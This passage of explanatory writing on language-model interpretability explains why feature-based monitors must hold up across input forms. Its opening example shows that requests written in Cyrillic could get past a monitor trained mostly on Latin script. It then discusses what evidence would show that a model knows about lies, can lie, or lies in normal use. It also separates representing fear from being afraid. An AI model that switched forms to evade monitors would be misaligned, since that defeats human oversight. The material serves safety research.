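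The monitor therefore needs to work reliably on every form of input it is likely to receive, because people who want to avoid detection can choose the form in which the feature fails. A high average across forms is not enough. If a feature caught 95% of requests in Latin script and 65% in Cyrillic, and 99% of ordinary requests were in Latin script, its average would be 94.7%, but someone who switched to Cyrillic would get past it 35% of the time.

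### Representing fear and being afraid

Having a concept of a mental state is different from being in that state, and invariance can lead people to confuse the two. Suppose a feature fires on descriptions of fear in ten languages, on pictures of frightened faces and on stories that never use the word. This would be good evidence that the model represents fear, but not that the model is afraid, just as a psychologist can recognise fear in all these forms without feeling it.

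Templeton and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they caution readers about lies. They separate three claims, each of which requires different evidence. A feature that distinguishes lies from honest mistakes in many languages supports the claim that the model knows about lies. To show that the model can lie, researchers need a case in which it asserts something that it represents as false. To show that it lies in normal use, they need to find such cases without steering the model or instructing it to deceive.

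Steering does not remove the difficulty. If amplifying a fear feature made a model write "I am afraid", that would show that the feature affects how the model describes itself, but the description could still be false. Amplifying the bridge feature, for example, made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Changes in behaviour are somewhat more informative, since a state of fear should affect choices as well as words, but they could also occur because the model is portraying a frightened character.

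If the fear feature responds equally to a frightened character, a review of a horror film and a dictionary entry, its activity does not indicate who, if anyone, is afraid. Testing it in more languages would not show whether the model itself is afraid, because the more uniformly the feature responds to fear in any text, the less its activity can show about the model's own state.
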